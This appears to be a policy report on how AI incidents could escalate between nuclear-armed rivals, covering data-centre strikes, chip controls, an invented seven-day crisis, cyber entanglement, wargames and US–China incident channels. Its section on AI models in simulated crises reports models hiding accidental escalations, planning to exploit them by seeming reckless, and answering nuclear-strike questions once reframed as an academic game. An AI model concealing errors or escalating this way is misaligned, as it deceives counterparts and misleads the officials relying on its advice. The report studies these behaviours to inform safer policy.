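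To slow a country's AI development, an attack must also do lasting damage. In a quantitative model of attacks on American and Chinese computing hardware, the delay was roughly one to five years, and a government could offset much of it by taking over the surviving chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips and uses 20,000 for its leading AI project. An attack destroys 60,000, including all those used by the project. If the government seizes half of the remaining 40,000, the project has 20,000 again, and businesses bear the loss.

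Attacks on nuclear sites show that the effect of a strike depends partly on how the target responds. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret nuclear programme. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the suspected reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. AI projects are probably closer to the Iraqi case, since their researchers, code and copies of models can survive the loss of a building.

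Finally, retaliation must stay limited. Stokes suggests that cyber sabotage might not provoke a large response, which fits the record of past cyber operations. Secret sabotage of a training run might never be discovered. But a government that suspects sabotage may blame it for ordinary engineering failures and retaliate for something nobody did. Bombing is much harder to ignore. Syria did not strike back when Israel bombed it in 2007, but Israel stayed silent about the attack, which let Syria's leaders avoid public humiliation. China would find it hard to deny that a large data centre on its territory had been bombed.

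William Hartung, who studies arms policy at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, replied that such strikes could start a war between nuclear powers. He said hitting data centres because of how they might be used "would be the height of recklessness". TechRadar asked whether China would then be entitled to bomb American data centres for the same reason. Supporters could answer that the United States would use AGI more responsibly, but Chinese leaders would have no reason to accept that.

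In March 2026, Iranian drones attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of dozens of other facilities run by American companies. The attacks show that American computing facilities abroad are vulnerable, which weakens any plan that assumes only the other side would lose data centres. However, Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel, so the attacks don't show how a country at peace would react.

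The four premises must all be true. If, for illustration, each has an 80 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. A cyber operation against a server being used to attack a hospital may still be justified, because its target and purpose are clear and its operators can stop it. The case for bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country is much weaker, and no AI-enabled incident so far has come close to justifying it.

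Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a different response to the same fear. Drawing on measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than race to AGI or restrict progress. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before one happens. The strategy's weakness is that nobody can be sure in advance which breakthroughs a country could survive.

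### When a safety measure looks like an attempt to cripple a rival

A government may restrict chips or models because it fears another incident, but the country that loses access has to guess the motive. American policy gives China some reason for suspicion. CSIS argues that the chip controls are mainly about the pursuit of advanced AI, not about chips themselves. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, around 2021 and 2022, a general concern about the misuse of AI became a concern about China in particular. Stokes recommends preventing American technology from helping Chinese AI and also opening diplomatic channels with China about AI. Chinese officials may conclude from the first policy that the second is not sincere.

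In a hypothetical case, criminals use a Chinese open-weight model to disrupt American hospitals, and Washington responds by banning all chip sales to China. The criminals could continue, because the ban would not remove existing copies of the model. It would mainly slow the development of future Chinese models, including harmless ones. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington had used the incident as an excuse. It might then restrict exports of the rare earth metals that American manufacturers need, or stop sharing information about the attackers.

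Narrower measures would be easier to defend. Washington could ask the developer and Chinese hosting companies to help identify the attackers, and require hosting companies everywhere, including American ones, to close the accounts used in the attacks. It could restrict a data centre if there was evidence that the attackers were still using it, and promise to lift the restriction once the attacks stopped.

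A rule that applies to every country can still seem biased. The American data centre bill would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against harm from AI, according to Sherwood News' *Sen. Sanders and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez introduce data center moratorium bill*. The ban names no country, but an American official would presumably decide whose laws were good enough. China, which already regulates AI services, would probably see bias if it failed the test while an American ally with weaker laws passed.

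Before restricting a rival's access, officials should check whether the measure would have prevented the incident and whether they would impose it on an ally in the same position. They should also write down the conditions for lifting it. If they cannot name any, the rival has good reason to treat the restriction as permanent. The rival may start stockpiling chips, moving data centres to protected sites or refusing to discuss incidents involving its own models.

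## Checking how responses combine and whether they create pressure to strike first

After a serious incident, several ministries act at once, each choosing measures for its own task. Other governments see these measures together, often without knowing the reasons for them. Before ministers approve another response, the team should therefore check which measures interfere with each other and whether together they look like preparation for war.

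### Seven days in an invented crisis

Arvania and Belmark are fictional neighbouring countries with nuclear weapons. On day 1, an AI agent breaks into the company that runs the records systems of 60 Arvanian hospitals, which have to turn patients away. On day 2, Arvanian analysts find a hacking tool linked to Belmark, although criminals use it too. On day 4, doctors near the border report nine young adults with a severe lung infection that the usual tests cannot identify. Criminals ran the intrusion and the outbreak is natural, but neither government knows this by day 7.

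| Day | Arvania's response | Purpose | How Belmark may read it | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cyber agency disconnects the hospitals and moves military communications to backup systems | Stop the agent from spreading | Arvania is protecting its command system before a war | Disease reporting, because hospitals cannot send case records |
| 2 | The foreign ministry publicly demands that Belmark stop its attacks | Deter another attack | Arvania is preparing an excuse to use force | The health ministry's later request for Belmark's case data |
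| 3 | The intelligence agency breaks into Belmark's military networks | Learn who ordered the intrusion | Arvania is getting ready to disable Belmark's forces | The foreign ministry's claim that it only wants the attacks to stop |
| 5 | The health ministry closes the border and gives antiviral drugs to soldiers and nurses first | Slow the outbreak and protect essential staff | Arvania blames Belmark for the disease, or plans to spread it | Contact tracing, because some travellers avoid official crossings |
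| 6 | The defence ministry moves troops and aircraft away from crowded bases | Keep the disease from disabling whole units | Arvania wants its forces to survive retaliation | The health ministry's travel limits, because troops may carry the infection |
| 6 | The trade ministry bans chip exports to Belmark | Prevent more AI-run attacks | Arvania has begun an economic war | The police request for records from Belmark's AI companies |
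| 7 | The foreign ministry brings home the families of its diplomats in Belmark | Protect them from angry crowds | Arvania expects a war within days | The embassy's work, because some staff leave with their families |

Each measure has a reasonable purpose, and no Arvanian minister wants a war. But Arvania's own analysts would be alarmed if Belmark switched its military communications, dispersed its aircraft and brought families home within one week.

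Some measures also make later ones harsher. Because the hospitals are disconnected, the health ministry cannot tell on day 5 whether the nine cases are the whole outbreak or a small part of it, so it closes the border completely. Better records might have justified a narrower limit. After the closure, Belmark's doctors stop answering Arvania's questions, so Arvania does not get the histories of similar patients in Belmark, which would have pointed to a natural source.

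Secrecy makes it harder for a government to notice how its own actions combine. Only a few Arvanian officials know about the intrusion into Belmark's military networks, so most of the ministers who approve dispersing aircraft cannot take it into account. If Belmark's technicians have found the intrusion, Belmark's leaders know more about the combined effect of these actions than most of Arvania's cabinet does.

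### How harmless signs add up

Belmark's analysts may treat each measure as a clue to Arvania's plans. Suppose they start with a 3 percent chance that Arvania is about to attack, and think each measure is twice as likely if it is about to attack than if it isn't. One measure raises their estimate to only about 6 percent, but three raise it to about 20 percent and five to about 50 percent.

The calculation exaggerates the danger because it treats the measures as independent, although the same two incidents prompted all of them. An analyst who knows about the hospitals and the outbreak would expect border controls and troop movements even if Arvania had no plans to attack. If each measure is only 1.2 times as likely before an attack as at other times, five of them raise the estimate from 3 percent to about 7 percent. Belmark's level of alarm therefore depends on how much it knows about the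 two incidents and whether it believes what it hears.

Unrelated events combined in this way in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the Able Archer exercise. American bases had recently tightened security because a bomb had killed 241 American service members in Beirut, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, Moscow told its stations abroad that American bases had gone on alert and hinted that a nuclear strike might be coming. The Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response. Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack, but a matching American alert would have given them another reason to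 fear one.

Ministers may sometimes want measures to reinforce each other. If a government announces an accusation, sanctions and expulsions on the same day, its rival can see that the ministries agree. This works best when every measure serves the same demand and the rival knows what would end them. A border closure intended to control disease adds nothing to this message, and may make the rival doubt that meeting the demand would end the measures.

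### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained how two sides that both want peace can still frighten each other into war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling asked whether two rational players could drive each other to attack in this way, as each one's fear increased the other's.

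A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how expecting an attack can lead a country to strike first. Suppose a country loses 60 if it strikes first, 100 if it is struck first, and nothing if both sides wait. If *p* is the leader's estimate of the chance that the other side will attack, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*. The loss from striking first is 60 whatever the other side was planning. The leader therefore strikes first when 100*p* is greater than 60, which means *p* is above 0.6.

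Now suppose the leader suspects an intrusion into the systems that carry orders to the country's forces. If the other side strikes first, those forces may never receive an order to respond, so being struck first now means a loss of 150. The leader strikes when 150*p* is greater than 60, so the cutoff falls to 0.4. The other side has not become more likely to attack, but the leader will now start a war at probabilities of attack that were too low to justify one before the suspected intrusion.

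By day 7, Belmark's analysts could put the chance of an Arvanian attack at 50 percent, after counting five measures as independent clues. With a cutoff of 60 percent, Belmark would wait. But if its technicians have found Arvania's intrusion in a command system, the cutoff is 40 percent and Belmark strikes. Arvania's intelligence agency broke in to find out who had attacked the hospitals, but the intrusion made an attack on Arvania more likely.

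Belmark's lower cutoff also makes Arvania more afraid of a strike. Arvania does not know how likely Belmark thinks an attack is. Suppose Arvania considers every estimate from 0 to 0.75 equally plausible. If Belmark's cutoff is 0.6, a fifth of that range lies above it, so Arvania sees a 20 percent chance that Belmark will strike. If Arvania learns that Belmark has found the intrusion and now has a cutoff of 0.4, the chance rises to about 47 percent.

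| Who suspects an intrusion | Belmark's cutoff | Arvania's estimate that Belmark will strike | Arvania's cutoff | Arvania's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | 20% | 0.6 | Wait |
| Arvania only | 0.6 | 20% | 0.4 | Wait |
| Belmark only | 0.4 | 47% | 0.6 | Wait |
| Both | 0.4 | 47% | 0.4 | Strike |

Arvania strikes only when both countries suspect an intrusion, because it then has more to fear from Belmark and more to lose by waiting. Belmark's leaders can follow the same reasoning and become almost certain that Arvania will strike. Both countries would still be better off if neither attacked.

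### What the calculation leaves out

The leaders in this model can only strike or wait. Real leaders can also ask for an explanation, repair the command system, or move some forces out of danger and decide later. The model also assumes its leaders know how much they stand to lose, and it leaves out allies, moral objections and officials who might refuse an order.

The most important omission may be retaliation. The gap between 60 and 100 assumes that a surprise attack would destroy much of the other side's ability to retaliate. If Belmark had missile submarines that Arvania could not find, Arvania's loss from striking first might be 95, and its cutoff would then be 0.95. Forces that can survive an attack therefore calm a crisis, provided that their commanders can still communicate with them.

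An intrusion might also make a leader less willing to strike first, because weapons that cannot receive an order to retaliate may also be unable to receive an order to attack. If the loss from striking first rises from 60 to 90, and the loss from being struck first is 150, the cutoff returns to 0.6. The model cannot show which effect is stronger, because that depends on how people react when they learn that their command system may not work.

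### How nuclear and conventional systems become entangled

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment has done much of the work on entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share systems. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) defines an "incidental attack" as a non-nuclear attack on a shared system that is meant to weaken only the rival's conventional operations. For example, an army that jams a satellite to stop the enemy from guiding its bombs might also unintentionally cut a link that carries nuclear orders.

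Acton gives four reasons why the risk is growing for the United States, Russia and China. Non-nuclear weapons, including cyber weapons, have become better at reaching command systems. The United States relies more on shared systems for its nuclear forces, and Russia and China probably do too. American cost-cutting since the Cold War has left fewer backups. All three countries are also developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on command systems.

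His 2018 article, *Escalation through Entanglement*, describes three ways in which such attacks could lead to nuclear war:

- Crisis instability: a country fears that it will lose the ability to use its nuclear weapons and fires them first, as in the calculation above.
- Misinterpreted warning: a country loses early-warning satellites or radars and concludes that the attacker wants to hide an approaching nuclear strike.
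- The damage-limitation window: a country believes it will soon be unable to find the enemy's missiles or shoot them down, so it attacks them while it still can.

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three further kinds of error that cyber operations can cause. A country may mistake spying for an attack, malicious code may spread by accident from a conventional system to a nuclear one, or a third party's operation may look like the rival's. An uncontrolled AI agent could cause any of these errors, since it may collect data nobody asked for, move between connected networks and leave traces that seem to come from a state.

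Better detection would not remove the pressure to strike first. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) points out that a government may strike first if it mistakes spying for preparation for a cyberattack, but also if it correctly detects real preparation.

Acton's argument rests on what is publicly known about weapons and military plans, because no country has ever used nuclear weapons after an incidental attack. The participants in the early debate were also almost all American, so a Carnegie Endowment study included Russian and Chinese authors. Still, much of his argument depends on how the systems are built, which a government can check for its own networks.

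Acton thinks governments should start with measures that do not need a rival's agreement. They can teach their officers that an attack on a shared system may have a conventional purpose, make one senior official responsible for the risk, and build command systems that can survive damage. Some choices involve trade-offs. NATO has few troops in the Baltic states, so to defend those countries it would probably need to attack command systems deep inside Russia while reinforcements arrived. Stationing more troops there would provoke Russia in peacetime but make those attacks less necessary in a war.

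A team handling an incident needs to know which networks an operation might touch. In the invented case, Arvania's intelligence agency may have wanted only the emails of Belmark's military hackers. If the same network also carries orders to missile units, Belmark will find the intrusion there and cannot verify its purpose.

### What 580 players did with a cyber weapon

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame that tested how 580 players in 115 teams reacted to threats against nuclear command systems. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a border region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

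The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first group had a cyber exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams in the second group learned that the neighbour had the same kind of access to their own command system. The third group had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a control group had neither. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability were almost identical, including the uncertainties.

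The researchers compared three hypotheses:

- Uncertainty about a vulnerable command system makes a state afraid, so it uses nuclear weapons early.
- The same uncertainty makes a state more cautious.
- Excessive confidence in a cyber exploit makes a state more aggressive.

| The team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
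| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The results contradict the main prediction of the first hypothesis. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and in the second only teams with an exploit did. No team cited fear about its own vulnerability as a reason for nuclear use in its written plan. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second thought it had made them more restrained, which supports the second hypothesis. One explained that they "thought NC3 [the nuclear command system] might be compromised". In the calculation, this restraint brings the cutoff back up to 0.6.

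The evidence for the third hypothesis is the most worrying. In the second scenario, 82 percent of teams that had the exploit but were not vulnerable themselves used it, as did 92 percent of teams that had it and were vulnerable. More than 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still wrote one into their plans. The exploit also encouraged other attacks. Of the 43 teams whose plans described disabling the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack on the neighbour's command system, and 19 of those combined it with other means, such as air strikes or special forces.

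An exploit lowers the losses ministers expect if they strike first. If they think it will cut those losses from 60 to 30, while their expected losses from being struck first stay at 100, their cutoff for striking first falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Arvania's intrusion could therefore be dangerous even if Belmark never finds it, because Arvania's ministers may start to believe they can switch off Belmark's missiles.

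Some teams reacted to vulnerability by giving lower-level commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or by planning to automate the decision. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on the command system, even a non-nuclear one. Such arrangements protect a state against losing contact with its forces, but make it easier for an accident or a false report to start a nuclear war. The first hypothesis predicted this behaviour, so it is partly right.

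The 21 percent in the headline result represents only about six teams, if the four groups were roughly equal in size. The teams faced no live opponent, so none of them saw the neighbour respond to a failed cyberattack. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be, to test the worst case. Only 16 percent of players had nuclear expertise, and 71 percent were American. As in other experiments, the comparison between groups is more reliable than any single percentage.

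The researchers recommend spreading command systems over more routes so that no attacker can be sure of disabling them. Warnings may also help. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on another wargame, with 1,090 players, in which threats deterred planned cyberattacks as often as planned conventional ones. But players rarely made such threats against cyber operations, apparently because they saw those operations as inevitable.

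### AI models in simulated crises

A minister with an hour to decide may ask an AI model how a rival will react. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behaved as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

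Payne built accidents into the game. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, even a threat, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with a more severe one. The program disclosed the accident to the model whose action it replaced, but showed the opponent only the resulting action. Accidental escalation occurred in 18 of the 21 games. That figure follows from the chances Payne chose, so it does not estimate how often real accidents happen. At 10 percent a move, the chance of at least one accident in 19 moves at the nuclear level is 86 percent.

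After an accident, no model ever told its opponent that the action had been unintended, although the instructions prompted it to consider doing so. Some planned to exploit the mistake by appearing reckless. Opponents often read an accident as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed a "consistent escalation bias". In two of the three cases where a model launched an all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2 had first chosen a lesser nuclear action and an accident made it more severe.

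GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting, in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines may not account for the whole difference. One story, in which each side learned that whoever struck first would probably survive, resembled an extreme form of Schelling's problem. Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of one such game. In another, Claude pointed to gaps in the intelligence and began by pulling its forces back.

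At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games, and no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer. But a later test suggests that these results depend heavily on the design of the game. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an article on the website War on the Rocks, describe three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers called Red and Blue:

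1. The models set their own goals. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.
2. Red received additional tactical nuclear weapons. The models again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
3. Red received an explicit objective, which was to settle the dispute on its own terms. The models then used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could write their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a list, so the two experiments differ in more than the objective. League and Dawson acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the escalation comes from the models or from the game. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the objective and the form of the moves separately.

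A prompt's wording can determine whether a model answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked whether a country should launch a nuclear strike. All nine models in the study answered when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

Neither Payne's games nor the War on the Rocks test predicts what human leaders would do. The models learned from text that includes a great deal of Cold War strategy, and they had no families or cities to lose and faced no voters, generals or allies. In the second scenario of the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, human teams used nuclear weapons in only 9 percent of games, and one player who pushed for nuclear use reported being overruled by his team. The gap between that 9 percent and the 95 percent in Payne's games shows that it would be misleading to treat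 models and people as substitutes for each other. It does not measure how much they differ, because the human game posed a single decision while Payne's could last 40 turns.

Running the same model thousands of times would not fix this, because each run would repeat the same biases. League and Dawson also found that, in games about the Napoleonic Wars, the models always had France invade Russia in 1812, even when the game gave France no reason to. A model may therefore give officials a familiar story instead of an analysis of their crisis.

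These experiments are useful for testing models that governments might consult. Officials who ask a model for advice should ask the question with and without a deadline, and with different objectives. They should also ask it to argue that the rival's last move was an accident. If the advice changes with the wording, it is too unreliable to support a decision about military forces.

### Changing the combination

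A government can judge how its measures combine only if someone sees all of them. It could let agencies act alone, which is faster, or give one official a complete list of measures, including secret operations, and the power to delay any of them. A sensible compromise is to let agencies contain an attack or isolate patients without asking, but require the official's approval for military movements, measures against another country and intrusions into foreign networks.

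The official can test the list of measures on analysts who do not know the reasons for them. The analysts should see only what the rival can see, in the order it would appear, and estimate the chance that an attack is coming. If their estimate is much higher than the ministers expected, the official should look for measures to drop, delay or narrow.

In the invented case, Arvania could drop two of the five measures that Belmark's analysts counted. It could delay the chip ban, which would have little effect for months, until investigators know who ran the intrusion. It could also keep diplomats' families in place unless they are in real danger. Dropping both measures would reduce Belmark's estimate from 50 to about 20 percent, even if its analysts still treated the remaining measures as independent. Arvania could also limit travel from every affected district, including its own, and spread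 out its soldiers while leaving nuclear-capable aircraft where they are.

Keeping the intelligence agency out of networks that may carry nuclear orders would be the most valuable change. The agency could instead ask the companies that host AI models for their records, though this might take longer and reveal less. But Belmark's cutoff would stay at 60 percent, far above an estimate of 20 percent.

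Restraint is also risky, because aircraft left on crowded bases would be easier to destroy if Belmark were planning an attack. Arvania should disperse them if it has separate evidence of an attack, such as missile units leaving their barracks. It should not count the hospital intrusion or the outbreak as that evidence. It could use an existing hotline to explain the dispersal.

A government can often tell when nobody is checking how its responses combine. For example, ministers may learn about one of their own operations from a rival's complaint, or two ministries may give different reasons for the same troop movement. If Belmark protested against the border closure, the aircraft and the chip ban as parts of one plan, that would be an especially clear warning, because Arvania's ministries never planned them together.

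## Informing the other side and the public, and ending the crisis

In the invented crisis, Belmark's analysts took Arvania's troop movements and chip ban as signs of war partly because nobody had explained the reasons for them. A government can prevent some of these misreadings by explaining its actions early. But a government planning an attack would also offer innocent explanations, so the other side needs a way to check them.

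### What to tell the other government

After an incident, a government should tell its rival what it knows, what it did not order, what it is doing, and what would end its response. On day 6, before any aircraft moved, Arvania could have sent Belmark a message like this:

> Someone has attacked our hospitals' records supplier, and nine people have a lung infection that we cannot identify. We do not know who or what caused either. We withdraw our demand of day 2. From noon we will move troops and some aircraft out of crowded bases to limit infection. Nuclear-capable aircraft will stay where they are. The units will return when doctors clear the bases. We will write again on day 9, whether or not we have learned more.

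Belmark can check the message against its satellite images, which show which aircraft moved and when. The message also withdraws an accusation that Arvania could not support, which makes it easier for Belmark's doctors to resume sharing case histories.

The message does not say which actions Arvania did not order. Arvania cannot truthfully claim to have stayed out of Belmark's networks, since its intelligence agency broke into them on day 3. If Arvania denied this and Belmark's technicians had already found the intrusion, Belmark would have no reason to believe the rest of the message. Arvania would do better to withdraw from the networks and make only promises it can keep, such as staying out of any system that carries nuclear orders.

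An explanation also has to reach the people who will interpret the event. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket, having notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch.

### "Our AI system did this without our approval"

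The hardest message to make believable is that an AI agent acted on its own. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, told Channel 4 News that the next incident might involve an American AI agent hacking a Chinese website, or the reverse, and that each side would need a way to convince the other that nobody had intended it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing thought such an incident would be more dangerous between countries that have little trust in each other, because neither would know whether a model had failed or someone had acted deliberately.

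A government's claim that the incident was an accident proves nothing by itself, because a guilty government would make it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If 90 percent of governments would claim an accident whether innocent or guilty, the claim leaves the chance of an accident at 50 percent. But if half of innocent governments and only a tenth of guilty ones would report the intrusion before the victim noticed it, such an early report raises the chance to about 83 percent. If the reporting government's logs then match the victim's records, and a match is three times as likely after an accident as after an attack, the chance rises to about 94 percent.

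If no early report comes, the chance that the incident was an accident falls only to about 36 percent, because an innocent government may not know what a company's agent has done. In the Medicare case, even the developer took weeks to find out.

| Evidence | Why it is hard to fake | How a guilty state might still use it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice | It alerts the victim, who can then close the flaw | Report the intrusion after taking what it wanted | How closely the sender monitors its AI systems |
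| Shared logs | The victim can compare them with its own records | Edit the logs, or hide the instructions behind the attack | The agent's task, tools and methods; customers' data |
| Visible shutdown | The victim can see whether the activity stops at the announced time | Stop an operation that had already finished | Which systems the sender controls and how quickly it can stop them |
| Outside inspection | Experts can question staff and look for missing records | Show inspectors a prepared site | The model's parameters, its security weaknesses and perhaps other secret operations |

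Early notice reveals the least, so it should usually come first, even if it contains little more than a time, a target and a contact's name. It is most convincing when the sender gives something up by sending it, as when a spy service loses access by reporting a flaw it could have kept using. A government's report of an intrusion that the victim has already repaired is less convincing because the government loses nothing by sending it.

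Logs are more revealing, but the sender can limit what it hands over. It can immediately send a cryptographic hash of the logs, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone later altered them, and release extracts after lawyers and intelligence officers have read them. The hash does not show that the logs were accurate when it was made. The victim can test that by asking what the agent did during a particular hour, without revealing its own record of that hour until the sender answers.

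Shutting down the agent limits the damage but does not show whether the incident was an accident or a state operation, since an agent that stops on command was evidently under someone's control by then in either case. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, the victim also cannot be sure that no copy is still running elsewhere. Outside inspectors could learn more, but few governments would open a military AI laboratory to foreigners if only files had been stolen. If people had died or the agent had entered a nuclear command system, governments might accept a small team from neutral countries that worked on site and took no copies.

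Even a weak explanation can help prevent retaliation if the event itself looks accidental. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan and killed nobody. India acknowledged it two days later, after Pakistan had already announced it, and blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan asked why India had not told it at once and demanded a joint investigation, which India refused. India later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan still did not retaliate, probably in part because a single unarmed missile made no sense as an attack. An AI agent copying passwords from a ministry would not look accidental, because spies do the same.

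### What denial achieves

A government whose agent has caused harm may be tempted to deny involvement. *Denying the Obvious*, a 2024 paper in International Organization, reports experiments suggesting that denial can work when the evidence is weak. In the scenario, given in full in the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious*, unknown ships attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two. Independent observers said the attackers looked like Iranian naval vessels. Half of the American respondents then read that Iran denied involvement, and half read that it claimed responsibility.

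Respondents said how strongly they supported condemnation, sanctions, air strikes, and war followed by invasion. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100, where higher scores meant more support for escalation. They then repeated the experiment with Qatar as the suspect, and again with much stronger evidence against Iran, including satellite images and intelligence that its leaders had ordered the attack.

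| Suspect | Evidence | Respondents | Effect of denial on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Observers' descriptions | 954 | 13.7 points lower |
| Qatar | Observers' descriptions | 477 | 20.4 points lower |
| Iran | Witnesses, satellite images, intelligence and press investigations | 492 | 3.0 points lower, only weakly significant |

Denial worked partly by making people less sure who was responsible. In the first experiment, this uncertainty accounted for between a fifth and nearly half of the effect, depending on the method of analysis. Respondents who read a denial also worried less that doing nothing would hurt the United States' reputation. Denial had almost as much effect on the most hawkish respondents (a reduction of about 13 points) as on the least hawkish (about 15 points).

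The experiments compared denial with a claim of responsibility, so they cannot show whether denial is better than silence. They also did not test the message "it was ours, but we did not order it". A government that admits its agent was responsible can no longer rely on doubt about who did it, only on doubt about intent.

Even so, the third experiment is a warning to a government that plans to deny an AI incident. Hosting companies, developers and victims all keep records, and someone may compare them within weeks. The denial might then have brought a short period of calm but damaged the credibility the government would need when it finally said that nobody had ordered the attack. The experiments did not measure how people react when a denial is shown to be false.

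### The American and Chinese incident channel

Participants in RAND's exercises wanted a confidential channel to China before a crisis began, and the two governments have agreed to create one for AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a channel and to faster work on military crisis communications when they met in Washington later that week, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

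The two governments described the accompanying talks differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It also said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a more careful Chinese reply, that Beijing "respects the US side's wording". A Chinese spokesman later referred to an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The name itself matters little, but officials who cannot agree on one may also find it hard to agree on which incidents to report.

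Progress after the summit was slow. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington was going to propose. Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, and that he expected the talks to cover ways of testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). They had yet to settle the details when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*).

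The presidents discussed AI at that meeting, so some exchange took place before the deadline. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed a round of formal dialogue for 27 November, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. That report appeared before the date, and it remains unconfirmed whether they met.

China's commerce ministry said the first round of the US-China AI dialogue, in September, took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives the talks senior leaders and regular meetings, but a trade dispute could interrupt them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. The incident channel should therefore have its own staff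 and keep working when the trade talks stop.

### Human authority and a military hotline

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for keeping an AI accident from looking like an attack. They had taken part in a dialogue, run by Brookings and Tsinghua University since 2019, that helps inform official talks. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises their proposals.

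Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit bans on AI autonomously deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both countries could use the phrase while allowing their machines very different degrees of autonomy.

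Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. He is concerned that when defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity, the other side might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" may be the most useful message in the first hour, because it is often the only one an official can honestly give.

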